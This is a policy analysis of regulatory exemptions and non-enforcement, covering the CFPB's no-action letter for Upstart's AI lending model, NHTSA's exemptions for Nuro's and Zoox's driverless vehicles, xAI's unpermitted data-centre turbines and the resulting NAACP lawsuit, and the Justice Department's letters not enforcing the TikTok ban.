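In February 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that Upstart would charge a hypothetical graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, almost $3,500 more over a five-year loan than an otherwise identical graduate of New York University. A group of senators wrote to Upstart's chief executive that month about the use of education data. The comparison was evidence that a person's school could change the price of a loan, but not of how much Black borrowers paid on average.

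Late that year, Upstart agreed to let the law firm Relman Colfax independently monitor its lending model. According to CFPB, the monitor found "statistically and practically significant" disparities in approvals for Black applicants. The firm ended the relationship after it and Upstart could not agree on how to assess compliance with the act, and it published its final report in March 2024.

The monitor's finding and the 2019 results can both be right, because a model can reject Black applicants more often than white ones and still approve more of them than a traditional model would. A disparity does not by itself prove a violation, because the lender may have a legitimate need for the practice and no fairer way to meet it. But the monitor did examine the gap between groups, which the published 2019 figures had left out.

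### A firmer promise, and why Upstart gave it up

The bureau replaced the first letter on 30 November 2020, under a revised policy. This time the bureau itself, not just its staff, promised to take no action while the letter remained in force. The new letter also covered the bureau's power to punish unfair, deceptive or abusive practices. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues new no action letter to Upstart* (2020) lists the new letter's stricter conditions. Upstart had to notify the bureau of significant changes before making them, test variables for their effects on different groups, and research less discriminatory models.

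Upstart's shares began trading about two weeks later, giving the company an initial market value of $1.88 billion. In 2021, its partner banks made 1.3 million loans worth $11.8 billion.

On 13 April 2022, Upstart told the bureau that it planned to add many new variables to its model, according to CFPB (2022). The bureau asked for more time to review them. On 27 May, Upstart asked the bureau to shorten the letter's term so that the letter would expire three days later, and the bureau ended it on 8 June. An Upstart executive quoted by Banking Dive (2022) said the company needed to keep its risk models accurate "during a period of significant economic change". He added that the company would keep testing every update for fairness before releasing it.

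In its termination order, the bureau said that it had never endorsed the model and had not done the analysis needed to decide whether it was lawful. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no action letter* (2022) reports that the bureau explained the delay by saying it thought it would have to monitor the model more rigorously, which would take more time and staff, because the public might mistake the letter for an endorsement. Yet Upstart had been sending it information every quarter since 2017, so the bureau had collected results for nearly five years without deciding the legal question that had led Upstart to request the letter.

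Upstart evidently valued quick updates more than the letter's protection, which was probably worth less by then than in 2017. The company had already raised money from the public, and in May 2022 the bureau had called its no-action programme ineffective and replaced the office that ran it.

### From individual letters to a rule for all lenders

The bureau let its no-action and sandbox policies expire on 30 September 2022. According to ICBA's *CFPB ending no action letter sandbox policies* (2022), it did so because it had concluded that the policies were not producing innovation that helped consumers, and that they gave outsiders too little information and too little chance to comment.

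The bureau had also given a sandbox approval to Payactiv, the only company offering advances on wages to receive one. It found evidence that Payactiv was using the approval in its marketing to suggest an official endorsement, and ended the approval in June 2022 at the company's request.

In January 2025, the bureau issued a new policy meant to prevent these problems. The bureau said it would not grant a letter on any topic to only one firm, and would invite an applicant's competitors to apply. It would also publish applications for 60 days of comment, forbid recipients to advertise their letters, and generally refuse applications filed for companies by its former lawyers. Each letter would last two years.

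Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Reboots Policy Statements for No-Action Letters and Compliance Assistance Sandbox Approvals* (2025) notes that the bureau issued the no-action policy without public comment, days before President Trump returned to office. The bureau's new leadership withdrew many of its guidance documents that May. It is unclear whether the policy is still in force.

The bureau then removed the legal risk that had led Upstart to seek relief, at least in its own rules. Regulation B has not recognised disparate impact for any lender since 21 July 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the bureau had already stopped using the doctrine in supervision and enforcement. Intentional discrimination remains illegal.

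The bureau has therefore now given every lender relief on disparate impact, without requiring the tests and reports that Upstart had to provide. But the change is not good evidence of an exemption cascade, because it rests on the bureau's reading of the act rather than on evidence from Upstart's loans, and it followed a wider retreat from disparate impact under the Trump administration. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) cautions that courts may not accept the bureau's reading. If they don't, lenders could still face private lawsuits, with no agreed standard for testing an AI model.

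### What the letter did for Upstart's rivals

Upstart's letter was the only one the bureau issued under its original 2016 policy (CFPB, 2019), which it had designed to produce no more than three letters a year. The bureau issued several more under the revised policy, including one that covered over 1,600 housing-counselling agencies, but no other AI lender appears to have received a letter like Upstart's.

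The CFPB argues that the letter gave Upstart an advantage, because other companies had similar models but Upstart became the market leader after receiving it. This is plausible, since outsiders seem to have read the letter as a sign that the model was lawful, and Upstart had complained that legal uncertainty was keeping investors away. But the order of events does not prove that the letter caused the growth. Upstart may have grown because its model worked well or because it signed up more banks, and no published comparison separates these explanations.

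Rivals could not learn how to satisfy the bureau from the 2019 figures, though the figures told them something. Upstart's detailed test results and compliance plan were confidential, and the bureau said its letter did not endorse any particular variable or technique. Upstart itself complained in its 2020 application that regulators still had not said what test results would suggest an unjustified disparate impact. The SEC's orders for exchange-traded funds, by contrast, had public conditions that competitors could copy and the agency could later turn into a rule.

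### Approving a model that keeps changing

Upstart released nine major versions of its model between 2014 and 2020, along with many minor ones. At that rate, a three-year letter would span four or five major versions. The model can also change without new variables, because Upstart trains it on the repayment records of new loans. Even if Upstart froze the model, its effects could change when a partner bank brought in different applicants.

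In its 2025 policy, the bureau tried to deal with this by cancelling a letter automatically if the product no longer matched its description, unless the bureau had approved an amendment. It expected to decide on amendments within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The bureau said the rule would prevent "bait-and-switch" tactics, in which a company negotiates a letter and then changes the product. That is a harsh description of Upstart, which gave notice of its new variables as the letter required. A credit model also becomes less accurate as the economy changes if its maker never updates it.

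Part of the difficulty is deciding how precisely to describe the model. If the description lists every variable, the next version may void the letter, but if it states only that the company uses AI to assess credit risk, the letter still applies after almost any change, including one that makes the model discriminatory.

A regulator could instead approve a testing procedure. It would set a minimum accuracy and a maximum difference between groups, let the lender release any version that met both limits, and check the results afterwards. It would have to decide how large a disparity is acceptable and how much accuracy a lender should give up to reduce it. The bureau never published such limits for Upstart. If it had, it could have applied them to every lender, and Upstart would have had much less need for its own letter.

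## Exemptions for driverless vehicles

Federal law forbids the sale of vehicles that don't meet the government's safety standards, so a company that wants to sell a car without a brake pedal needs a formal exemption, which requires more than a letter like Upstart's. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) decides applications under a statute that sets out what a manufacturer must show, how many exempt vehicles it may sell and how long the exemption lasts. By August 2026, NHTSA had granted exemptions for two driverless vehicle models, a delivery vehicle made by Nuro and a robotaxi made by Amazon's Zoox.

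### Standards written for human drivers

The federal standards cover equipment such as brakes, lamps, mirrors and airbags. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA does not approve new models before they go on sale. Section 30112 of title 49 of the US Code makes it illegal to sell a vehicle that does not comply with the standards.

Many of the standards assume a human driver, so they require wipers, mirrors and a brake pedal. The maker of a driverless car may want to use the driver's space for seats that face each other. The law on manual controls is less clear. Zoox's *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025) points out that NHTSA has accepted that a car can do without a driver's seat and some manual controls. But the agency still considers certain hand and foot controls, wipers and mirrors compulsory.

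None of the standards tests how well software drives. A company needs no exemption to install its driving software in an ordinary car with a steering wheel and pedals and run that car with nobody in the driver's seat. Most robotaxis on American roads are cars like this, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces a Host of Actions on Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). NHTSA can act if the software proves to have a dangerous defect, and some states require permits. An exemption therefore concerns the equipment a vehicle lacks, although the public is likely to worry more about how it drives.

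### How the exemption power works

Under section 30113, NHTSA can grant an exemption only if it finds that the exemption is in the public interest and consistent with the aims of the vehicle safety law. The manufacturer must also satisfy one of four grounds.

| Ground | What the manufacturer must show | Limit | Longest term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic hardship | Compliance would cause substantial hardship, despite good-faith efforts to comply | Only for companies that made no more than 10,000 vehicles in their latest year | 3 years |
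| New safety feature | The exemption would help it develop or test a feature at least as safe as the standard requires | 2,500 vehicles in any 12 months | 2 years |
| Low-emission vehicle | The exemption would help it develop or test the vehicle without unreasonably lowering its safety | 2,500 vehicles in any 12 months | 2 years |
| Equal overall safety | Compliance would prevent it from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as one that needs no exemption | 2,500 vehicles in any 12 months | 2 years |

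The manufacturer submits its application and evidence to NHTSA, which publishes a notice, normally takes public comments for 30 days, and then publishes its decision with reasons. Exempt vehicles must carry a permanent label naming the standards they don't meet. To renew an exemption, the manufacturer must apply again and pass the same test. After the exemption expires, the manufacturer can't make more exempt vehicles, but those it has already made can stay on the road.

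Any manufacturer may apply for an exemption under section 30113. Congress also passed a statute in 2015 that lets manufacturers test uncertified vehicles on public roads, but only if they existed before December of that year. Nuro, which became a manufacturer in 2018, could not use the testing exemption.

### Nuro's delivery vehicle

Nuro applied in October 2018 for an exemption for the R2X, an electric vehicle that carries goods but no people and travels at up to 25 miles per hour. Because it is slow and light, it has to meet only one federal standard, a short list of requirements for low-speed vehicles. NHTSA's *Nuro, Inc.; Grant of Temporary Exemption for a Low-Speed Vehicle* (2020) lifted three of them. The R2X did not need mirrors or a windshield of approved glass, and its rear camera could keep sending images while the vehicle moved forward. The agency also excused it from parts of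 the camera test that require a driver's seat, a steering wheel and a fuel tank.

The exemption ran from 11 February 2020 to 10 February 2022 and covered up to 2,500 vehicles in any 12-month period and 5,000 in total. NHTSA had taken almost 16 months to reach its decision. It asked the public 39 questions and doubled the usual comment period to 60 days.

NHTSA judged the R2X's safety by comparing it with a version that met every requirement. That version would also have been driverless, because the low-speed standard does not require manual controls. Nuro had already built a very similar vehicle, the R1, and had used it to deliver groceries in Arizona since December 2018. Mirrors would have been useless on both the R2X and the compliant version, and on the R2X they might have struck pedestrians. Approved glass protects people inside a vehicle and lets a driver see out, but the R2X had nobody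 inside, and the heavy, rigid glass would have interfered with Nuro's plan for a softer front end. NHTSA concluded that the R2X would be at least as safe as the compliant version.

The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected that this comparison left out how well the vehicle would drive. The group argued that mirrors are required on the assumption that a person will look in them and respond to what is there, so Nuro should have had to prove that its software would respond as well as a person would. NHTSA answered that, under the statute, the only question is whether the exemption makes a vehicle less safe. Both versions of the R2X would use the same software, so the software's quality could not affect that determination.

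Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety made a similar point about the rear camera, whose purpose is to get the driver to brake. NHTSA replied that the standard requires the camera to supply information and leaves the braking to whoever is driving.

NHTSA read the statute fairly. Nuro could legally have run thousands of R1s without the agency's approval, so refusing the exemption would have added mirrors to its fleet without improving the software. But comparing two driverless vehicles cannot show whether either is as safe as a van with a human driver, which is what a pedestrian would want to know. NHTSA reserved the option to consider the software in a later case if a vehicle needed relief from many more requirements.

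NHTSA regulated the automated driving through conditions on Nuro's exemption. Nuro had to tell NHTSA about any crash within 24 hours and supply detailed data within another seven days. Every 90 days it had to report the miles its vehicles had travelled, traffic violations, software changes and each time a remote operator had taken over. It also had to keep ownership of the vehicles, be able to stop them all at once, and suspend operations after any cyberattack that might affect safety. Nuro and a carmakers' trade group had asked for narrower reporting. The trade group also wanted reporting to end with the two-year exemption, but NHTSA applied the conditions for as long as the vehicles remained in use.

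### Why General Motors never got an exemption

In January 2018, nine months before Nuro, General Motors (GM) had asked for an exemption for a car without a steering wheel that its subsidiary Cruise would run as a taxi. GM later dropped that plan in favour of the Origin, a larger vehicle with two facing rows of seats, and filed a new petition in February 2022.

The Origin was a much harder case than the R2X because it carried passengers at ordinary road speeds. It therefore had to meet the full set of standards, including those on brakes and crash protection. NHTSA could not dismiss a rule that protects occupants on the grounds that the vehicle had no occupants.

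In October 2023, NHTSA had still not decided on GM's petition for the Origin. That month, a human-driven car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits and accused the company of withholding information about the crash. GM shelved the Origin in July 2024, citing its cost and the regulatory uncertainty over its unusual design, and withdrew the petition later that year.

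The robotaxi in the crash was a modified Chevrolet Bolt with a steering wheel and pedals, so it needed no federal exemption. The exemption process had kept Cruise's Origin off the road for years, but it gave NHTSA no authority over the company's software in an ordinary car.

### Zoox's route from self-certification to paid rides

In July 2022, Zoox announced that its robotaxi, which has no steering wheel or pedals and can drive in either direction, met every applicable standard. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) calls the company "an outlier in the industry" for certifying such a vehicle instead of seeking an exemption. The agency demanded an explanation in September 2022 and opened a formal inquiry in March 2023. In December 2024, after inspecting two of the vehicles, it told Zoox it had found several apparent violations.

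Zoox maintained that it had read the standards reasonably and in good faith, but in June 2025 it applied for an exemption "to resolve this matter". It made clear that it expected to keep its robotaxis on public roads in the meantime.

Zoox applied under section 30114, a separate power to exempt vehicles for purposes such as research and demonstrations. That section has no 2,500-vehicle limit. NHTSA had previously used it only for imports, exempting 347 foreign-built automated vehicles between 2016 and 2024. In April 2025 the agency opened the programme to American-built vehicles in a letter from its chief counsel, who reasoned that the statute does not mention a vehicle's origin. The change removed a disadvantage for every domestic manufacturer, and Zoox was the first to benefit.

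NHTSA granted the demonstration exemption on 4 August, two months after Zoox applied (NHTSA, 2025). Zoox could carry members of the public but not keep any fares. It could run no more than 50 vehicles at a time until it had reported on a full month of driving and discussed the results with the agency. NHTSA also set speed limits for each area and banned driving in heavy rain, thick fog or winds above 25 miles per hour. On the same day, it closed its inquiry without a final ruling on whether Zoox had broken the law, and its closing summary mentions no fine. Zoox had to cover or remove the labels stating that its vehicles complied.

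This set a poor example. GM asked for permission, waited and gave up, while Zoox put its vehicles on the road, argued with the regulator for three years and received an exemption. Zoox took a risk, since NHTSA could have ordered a recall, but another company comparing the two histories might well decide to build first and apply later.

PolicyRisk, a service that summarises federal notices, reports that Zoox applied on 22 August 2025 for permission to run a commercial service. NHTSA asked for public comments in March 2026 and granted the application on 30 July, on the ground that the vehicles are as safe overall as those that meet the standards. According to NHTSA (2026), the exemption lasts until 31 July 2028 and covers parts of eight standards, including those on brakes, mirrors, lamps, glass and crash protection. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year. It planned to start charging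 fares in Las Vegas in August, but InsideEVs notes that it still needed two state permits to charge them in California.

NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, treated the equipment and the driving software as separate questions, much as the agency had done for Nuro. In an interview reported by Carrier Management (2026), he said that Zoox's systems exceeded the performance required of a compliant vehicle, but that the agency still wanted to make sure the driving software worked properly. Three weeks before the grant, he had written to the whole industry about driverless cars getting in the way of police and other emergency services.

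NHTSA has tried to deal with changing software by splitting the permission in two. The exemption covers the missing equipment, while a separate "operational authorization" governs how Zoox may use the vehicles. The agency can widen the authorization as the software improves, or suspend it. Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* lists conditions much like Nuro's, including monthly reports and the ability to stop the whole fleet, along with a duty to disclose major software releases. This arrangement suits a changing product better than the CFPB's 2025 policy, under which a lender could lose its letter by updating its model. It also means NHTSA will settle some important terms after the public has commented.

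Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026) treats the grant as an advantage for one competitor. Zoox has a head start among companies whose vehicles lack manual controls, but others can apply on the same grounds. The paperwork may be a larger obstacle for them than Zoox's lead. NHTSA now expects applicants to describe their sensors, software, testing, emergency procedures and safety management in detail. Sidley calls the process resource-intensive, and Amazon, which owns Zoox, can bear that burden more easily than a start-up can.

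### What a limit of 2,500 vehicles achieves

In Nuro's case, NHTSA cited the small number of vehicles as one of its protections against risk. A cap limits the harm if the agency has misjudged a vehicle's safety. If Zoox built all 5,000 robotaxis that its exemption allows and each drove 150 miles a day, the fleet would cover about 274 million miles a year. At the average American rate of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, about three people a year would die in crashes involving these vehicles. If the robotaxis were twice as dangerous as average, they would cause about three additional deaths a year, compared with about 300 for a fleet of 500,000.

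But the cap limits the number of vehicles rather than the miles they drive, and a robotaxi may cover several times as many miles as a family car. The cap also applies to each exemption separately, so ten manufacturers could sell 25,000 vehicles a year between them. And because every vehicle in a fleet runs the same software, one fault can affect them all. Zoox had to recall its software shortly before the 2026 grant because of a problem with heavy smoke, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*. The initial limit of 50 vehicles in Zoox's demonstration was a better safeguard than a fixed annual number, because Zoox had to produce evidence before it could expand.

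The most serious weakness of the cap is that it doesn't apply to driverless cars that meet the standards. A company with bad software can deploy as many cars as the states allow if they have the required controls, such as a steering wheel, while a company with excellent software is limited to 2,500 a year if its cars lack a brake pedal.

The cap also gives companies that hope to sell many cars a reason to keep pressing for new standards. In October 2024, for example, Tesla unveiled the Cybercab, a two-seat car without a steering wheel or pedals, and Musk spoke of making at least two million a year. An exemption would cover about 0.125% of that number. As of August 2026, only Nuro and Zoox had each received an exemption for automated vehicles under section 30113. Tesla will not need one if it can certify that the Cybercab meets the standards.

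Some members of Congress have tried to raise the cap. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have raised it in stages to 100,000 vehicles a year for each manufacturer, but the Senate never passed its own version. A House draft in early 2026 proposed 90,000. Baker Donelson reports that efforts in Congress to update the vehicle safety law appear to have stalled. With a cap of 90,000, exemptions would no longer be limited to trials, and many companies could build a business on them and stop asking for better rules.

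### Whether one grant led to the next

When NHTSA exempted Nuro, Bloomberg Government's *Nuro Self-Driving Car Scores First Federal Regulator Approval* predicted that the decision would pave the way for dozens of other companies. More than six years passed before NHTSA granted another exemption under the same section. Nuro built only a small fleet and later turned to licensing its software to other companies.

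Earlier exemptions made some of the legal work easier. Critics had complained that Nuro was using the low-emission ground even though mirrors have nothing to do with an electric motor. NHTSA replied that it had never required such a connection, citing its exemptions for Toyota and Greenkraft, a truck maker. It also modelled Nuro's conditions on those it had set for imported driverless vehicles, and later set similar conditions for Zoox.

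Zoox's demonstration exemption probably made its commercial exemption easier to get, because NHTSA had by then received a year of reports on the same vehicles. On the day it announced the commercial exemption, the agency also issued an interim rule that lets any manufacturer get exemptions for vehicles it has already built. Previously, only vehicles built after an exemption took effect were eligible, which would have excluded Zoox's existing robotaxis.

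Even so, this is weak evidence of an exemption cascade. If Nuro's grant had been enough to start one, NHTSA would not have left GM's petition undecided for so long. The pace changed in 2025, when a new administration made faster approval a policy. The next test is an application from Robomart, whose low-speed driverless vehicle needs relief from the same standard as Nuro's. If NHTSA decides it much faster than it decided Nuro's, the earlier work will probably be part of the reason.

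### Exemptions and the general standards

NHTSA said in 2020 that Nuro's reports would help it write future rules. In 2022 it amended its crash-protection standards to allow for vehicles without steering wheels, although it had proposed that change before Nuro could have reported anything useful. Most other standards stayed as they were. By July 2026, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, the agency had proposed changes to the standards on brakes, wipers and several other items, but had only announced plans to revise the standard on mirrors and rear cameras.

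Nothing suggests that the exemptions caused this delay. Two small exemptions in six years can't have occupied many of the agency's staff, and companies such as GM and Tesla still wanted the standards changed. But the exemptions don't seem to have contributed much to the revisions either, because NHTSA didn't need vehicles on the road to work out that driving software doesn't use mirrors.

The reports would be far more useful for developing a standard on how well software drives, which NHTSA does not yet have. In July 2026 it announced a three-year, $5 million project to help create one, and Baker Donelson says the agency attached reporting conditions to Zoox's exemption expressly to collect data for such a standard. A House committee's draft bill on driverless trucks would address the question that Nuro's critics raised by requiring manufacturers to document that their trucks are at least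 as safe as comparable ones driven by people.

NHTSA is revising all eight of the standards from which it exempted Zoox, and says that individual exemptions may no longer be necessary once it has finished. That would end the unequal treatment of companies with unusual designs, but also the cap, the operational authorizations and the power to halt a fleet by withdrawing its exemption, because these apply only to exempt vehicles. Companies would still have to report certain crashes under a general order, and NHTSA could still recall defective software. But if NHTSA finishes the equipment standards before it has a driving standard, it will have less control over a robotaxi without a brake pedal than it has over Zoox's today.

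## Non-enforcement for xAI's turbines and for TikTok

NHTSA made Nuro and Zoox apply for their exemptions, and it published conditions and an end date for each. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, ran dozens of gas turbines at a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, for about a year without an air permit or a formal exemption. Local officials took the position that the turbines did not need a permit.

xAI makes the chatbot Grok and has belonged to SpaceX since February 2026. It opened the data centre, Colossus, in a former appliance factory in 2024. The local grid could not supply enough electricity at first, so from that summer xAI brought in gas turbines mounted on trailers.

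The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), a non-profit law firm, photographed the site from the air in March 2025 and counted 35 turbines, with a combined capacity of about 420 megawatts. Memphis's mayor had said xAI was running only 15 of them. SELC returned with a thermal camera the next month and found 33 giving off heat. It estimated that the turbines could emit 1,200 to 2,000 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which form smog and irritate the lungs.

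The nearest neighbourhood, Boxtown, is mostly Black and already had heavy industry around it. In April 2025, residents filled a public hearing to oppose xAI's request for a permit for 15 turbines. In June, tests commissioned by the city found no dangerous levels of ten pollutants but did not measure ozone, the main ingredient of smog. On 2 July, the Shelby County Health Department granted the permit, which allows the turbines to run until January 2027. SELC appealed on behalf of local groups. The county did not penalise xAI for the previous year because, in its view, the company had done nothing wrong.

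### The 364-day reading

Under the Clean Air Act, a company must get a permit before it builds a major source of pollution. A plant like xAI's counts as major if it could emit at least 250 tons a year of a regulated pollutant. The applicant must model the effect on local air and install the best available pollution controls, and the public can comment. The process can take a year or more, which is a long time for a company competing to train AI models.

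xAI argued that it needed no permit unless the turbines stayed for more than a year, and local health officials supported it, according to E&E News' *EPA pokes Musk over using unpermitted turbines for AI*. The limit, usually given as 364 days, comes from the federal definition of a "nonroad engine". This category covers portable machines such as the generators on building sites, and an engine drops out of it after more than 12 months in one place. Manufacturers certify nonroad engines to federal emission standards, so the people who use them don't need permits for stationary sources.

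But the definition also excludes any engine subject to EPA's standards for new stationary sources, which cover all but the smallest gas turbines. Under the 2006 version of those standards, a stationary turbine "may, however, be mounted on a vehicle for portability". A large turbine on a trailer was therefore a stationary source from its first day, regardless of the 364-day period.

The county could have made its mistake in good faith, by assuming that EPA treated temporary turbines like temporary boilers and piston engines, which the agency had long left out of its stationary standards. In the Federal Register (2026), EPA called the lack of a similar provision for turbines anomalous. It also acknowledged that turbines are a kind of internal combustion engine and could in theory be nonroad engines. However, SELC wrote to the county in August 2024 that the turbines needed permits, so officials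 had the opposing argument for most of the time that xAI was running them.

### The second site, in Mississippi

On 25 July 2025, three weeks after the Memphis permit, an xAI executive told Mississippi's environmental regulator that the company planned to use turbines in Southaven, just across the state line. The regulator replied four days later that the turbines would be exempt. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that the regulator considered them mobile because each sat on a trailer, and temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months.

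The Southaven plant powers a second data centre, Colossus 2. In a federal lawsuit, the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, used satellite photographs and emails from xAI's consultants to the regulator to trace the plant's growth. Its *Complaint* (2026) reports three turbines on 1 August 2025, 18 by the end of October and 27 by early January. In May 2026, the NAACP asked the court for an emergency order after xAI added six more, which Earthjustice's *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution* describes as some of the largest on the site. Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) puts the total at 57 in June.

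The turbines were not very mobile. Each weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is about as long as two lorry trailers end to end, according to the plaintiffs, as cited by Greenberg Traurig. The NAACP also says that xAI laid concrete pads under them and built exhaust stacks at least three storeys high. Any turbine that arrived on 1 August 2025 and stayed would have passed the 12-month limit in August 2026, even as the regulator interprets it.

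The table compares the yearly limits in the Memphis permit with the NAACP's estimates of what the first 27 Southaven turbines could emit.

| Tons a year | Memphis permit (15 turbines, 247 megawatts) | Southaven estimate (27 turbines, 495 megawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen oxides | 87 | 1,700 |
| Carbon monoxide | 94 | 580 |
| Particulate matter | 73 | 180 |
| Formaldehyde | 9.8 | 19 |

Southaven had twice the capacity of Memphis but could emit almost 20 times as much nitrogen oxide. Pollution controls probably explain most of the difference. The Memphis permit is based on every turbine having selective catalytic reduction, which removes most nitrogen oxides from the exhaust. The NAACP says only the 14 smaller turbines in Southaven had it. Potential emissions of particulate matter, which the system does not remove, were higher at Southaven roughly in proportion to its capacity.

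The Southaven figures come from xAI's opponents and describe what the turbines could emit, which may be more than they did emit. A thermal image taken in October 2025 showed at least nine of the 18 turbines running. Still, the estimate for nitrogen oxides is nearly seven times the threshold for a major source, so the plant would cross it even if the NAACP's estimate were several times too high. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports a later allegation that the total is more than 5,000 tons.

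xAI had learned in Memphis that it could start its turbines first and deal with a permit later. That probably encouraged it to do the same in Mississippi, less than ten miles away, where it used much the same argument. There is less reason to think that the Memphis case influenced Mississippi's regulator, who may have reached the same reading of the rules independently.

### EPA's rule on temporary turbines

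EPA rejected a full exemption in January 2026, when it revised its standards for gas turbines. Instead, it created a category for temporary turbines, which can stay at one site for up to 24 months with much less testing and paperwork. EPA's *New Source Performance Standards for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026) still requires these turbines to meet a limit on nitrogen oxides. If one stays longer than 24 months, EPA will treat it as never having been temporary, and its owner can be liable for the whole period. A company also can't keep the status by swapping one temporary turbine for another.

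EPA confirmed that turbines on vehicles remain subject to the standards, as they always had been. It worried that exempting temporary turbines before writing nonroad standards for them might leave them with no emission standards to meet. The rule's nonroad exclusion will take effect only if EPA adopts such standards. Even Trinity Consultants, the firm that corresponded with Mississippi about xAI's turbines, tells clients in *EPA Finalizes NSPS KKKKa* that the exclusion is not yet available.

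EPA's rule sets emission standards and confirms that such turbines are stationary sources, so whether a site needs a permit depends on how much it could emit. Earthjustice, an environmental law group that represents the NAACP with SELC, says EPA ruled that the turbines need permits, which is a little more direct than the rule itself. EPA also suggested that states write a standard permit for small groups of temporary turbines. Any company could use such a permit, which would remove much of the delay that xAI wanted to avoid, though not for a plant as large as Southaven's.

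Collins and Boudreau (2026) report in *'Mobile' Sources For On-Site Generation May Be A Risky Bet* that EPA's air chief, Aaron Szabo, confirmed in March that the agency was considering treating large generators at data centres as mobile sources. The law firm Clark Hill explains that this would exempt the turbines from the permits that new stationary sources need. xAI's reading would then apply to everyone. EPA says that several stakeholders want this change, but no other data centre operator appears to have publicly defended unpermitted turbines on the same grounds.

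### The lawsuit over Southaven

The Clean Air Act lets private citizens sue a polluter. The NAACP did so in April 2026, asking the court to stop the turbines until xAI had permits and to impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. One violation lasting a year could cost about $45 million.

On 15 June, the Department of Justice asked to join the case and have it dismissed. *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) argued that enforcing federal law belongs to the executive branch, so citizens may not pursue a case that the government wants dropped. This argument did not rely on the turbines being lawful. The department also submitted a declaration from a Pentagon official, Cameron Stanley, who called Grok's availability "a matter of paramount national security" and said that Grok had helped American forces strike 2,000 targets in 96 hours. Mississippi's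 governor supported the motion.

Harvard EELP's *A Legal Challenge with Major Implications for Citizen Suits* reports that the United States had never before joined a citizen suit against a private defendant to argue that the court must dismiss it. The Clean Air Act lets the government block some citizen suits, but only if the government is "diligently prosecuting" the violation itself. Congress would have had little reason to include that condition if the government could block a suit while doing nothing.

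Judge Debra Brown rejected the government's claim on 19 October. The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026) explains that she let the government take part in the case but found nothing in the act allowing it to end the suit alone. The government had already tried to appeal, treating her delay as a refusal, but she held the appeal premature, and a higher court declined to pause the case.

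On 30 October, Brown also refused xAI's own request for dismissal. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) quotes her conclusion that the turbines "are not 'mobile sources'" under Mississippi's plan for meeting federal air standards. The NAACP says the plan exempts mobile sources but not temporary ones. xAI said it had relied on the regulator's letter. According to Stan, Brown accepted that the regulator had told the company its position but held that the court did not have to follow it.

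xAI's letter therefore had the same weakness as Upstart's: it could not bind a court. It may still help the company later, because judges consider a polluter's good-faith efforts to comply when they set penalties. Brown has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law, but her reading of "mobile sources" removes its main defence.

### TikTok and the Attorney General's letters

Mississippi's regulator said that the law did not cover xAI's turbines, but nobody could say the same of TikTok, because Congress had named the app in the statute. The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, signed in April 2024, was a special law that burdened a named firm, TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance. From 19 January 2025, it banned app stores and hosting companies from carrying TikTok in the United States unless ByteDance had sold it. A company that broke the ban could owe up to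 $5,000 for each American user it gave access to, or up to $850 billion for all 170 million users.

The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the statute on 17 January 2025 in *TikTok v. Garland*. The justices accepted that Congress could single out TikTok because of its size and because the Chinese government might obtain the data it collects. TikTok briefly shut down in the United States, and Apple and Google removed it from their app stores.

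The statute allowed the president one extension of up to 90 days, provided he certified to Congress that binding agreements for a sale were in place. President Trump made no such certification. On 20 January 2025, his first day in office, he ordered the Attorney General not to enforce the statute for 75 days, and he later extended the delay with four more orders. The statute went unenforced for a year, until January 2026, when ByteDance handed the American business to a joint venture in which it kept just under 20%.

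Apple and Google did not restore TikTok until February 2025, after the Justice Department had reassured them in writing. Attorney General Pam Bondi later sent letters to at least ten companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, telling them that they had broken no law and that the department was "irrevocably relinquishing" any claims against them. She reasoned that the ban had to give way to the president's constitutional duties over national security and foreign affairs. The letters became public in July 2025, after Tony Tan, a software engineer, sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act.

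Bondi went much further than the CFPB's staff, who could revoke Upstart's letter at any time. She tried to prevent a later Attorney General from bringing a case over conduct that Congress had banned. No court has decided whether an Attorney General can give up claims in this way when there is no lawsuit to settle, and the usual time limit for such penalties is five years, so the companies still face some risk.

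### Setting priorities and dispensing with a law

English kings once claimed a power to excuse individuals from Acts of Parliament. James II, a Catholic, used it to appoint Catholics as army officers although a 1673 statute barred them. In *Godden v. Hales* (1686), judges whom he had largely chosen himself upheld the practice. He then suspended the laws against Catholics and Protestant dissenters altogether.

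After James fled, Parliament responded with the Bill of Rights of 1689, which declared that the Crown could not suspend laws (set them aside for everyone) without Parliament's consent. It also condemned the power of dispensing with laws (excusing particular people from them) "as it hath been assumed and exercised of late", and made future dispensations void unless the statute itself allowed them. Modern waivers follow the same principle. NHTSA may exempt Zoox from a brake standard because Congress gave it limited power to do so.

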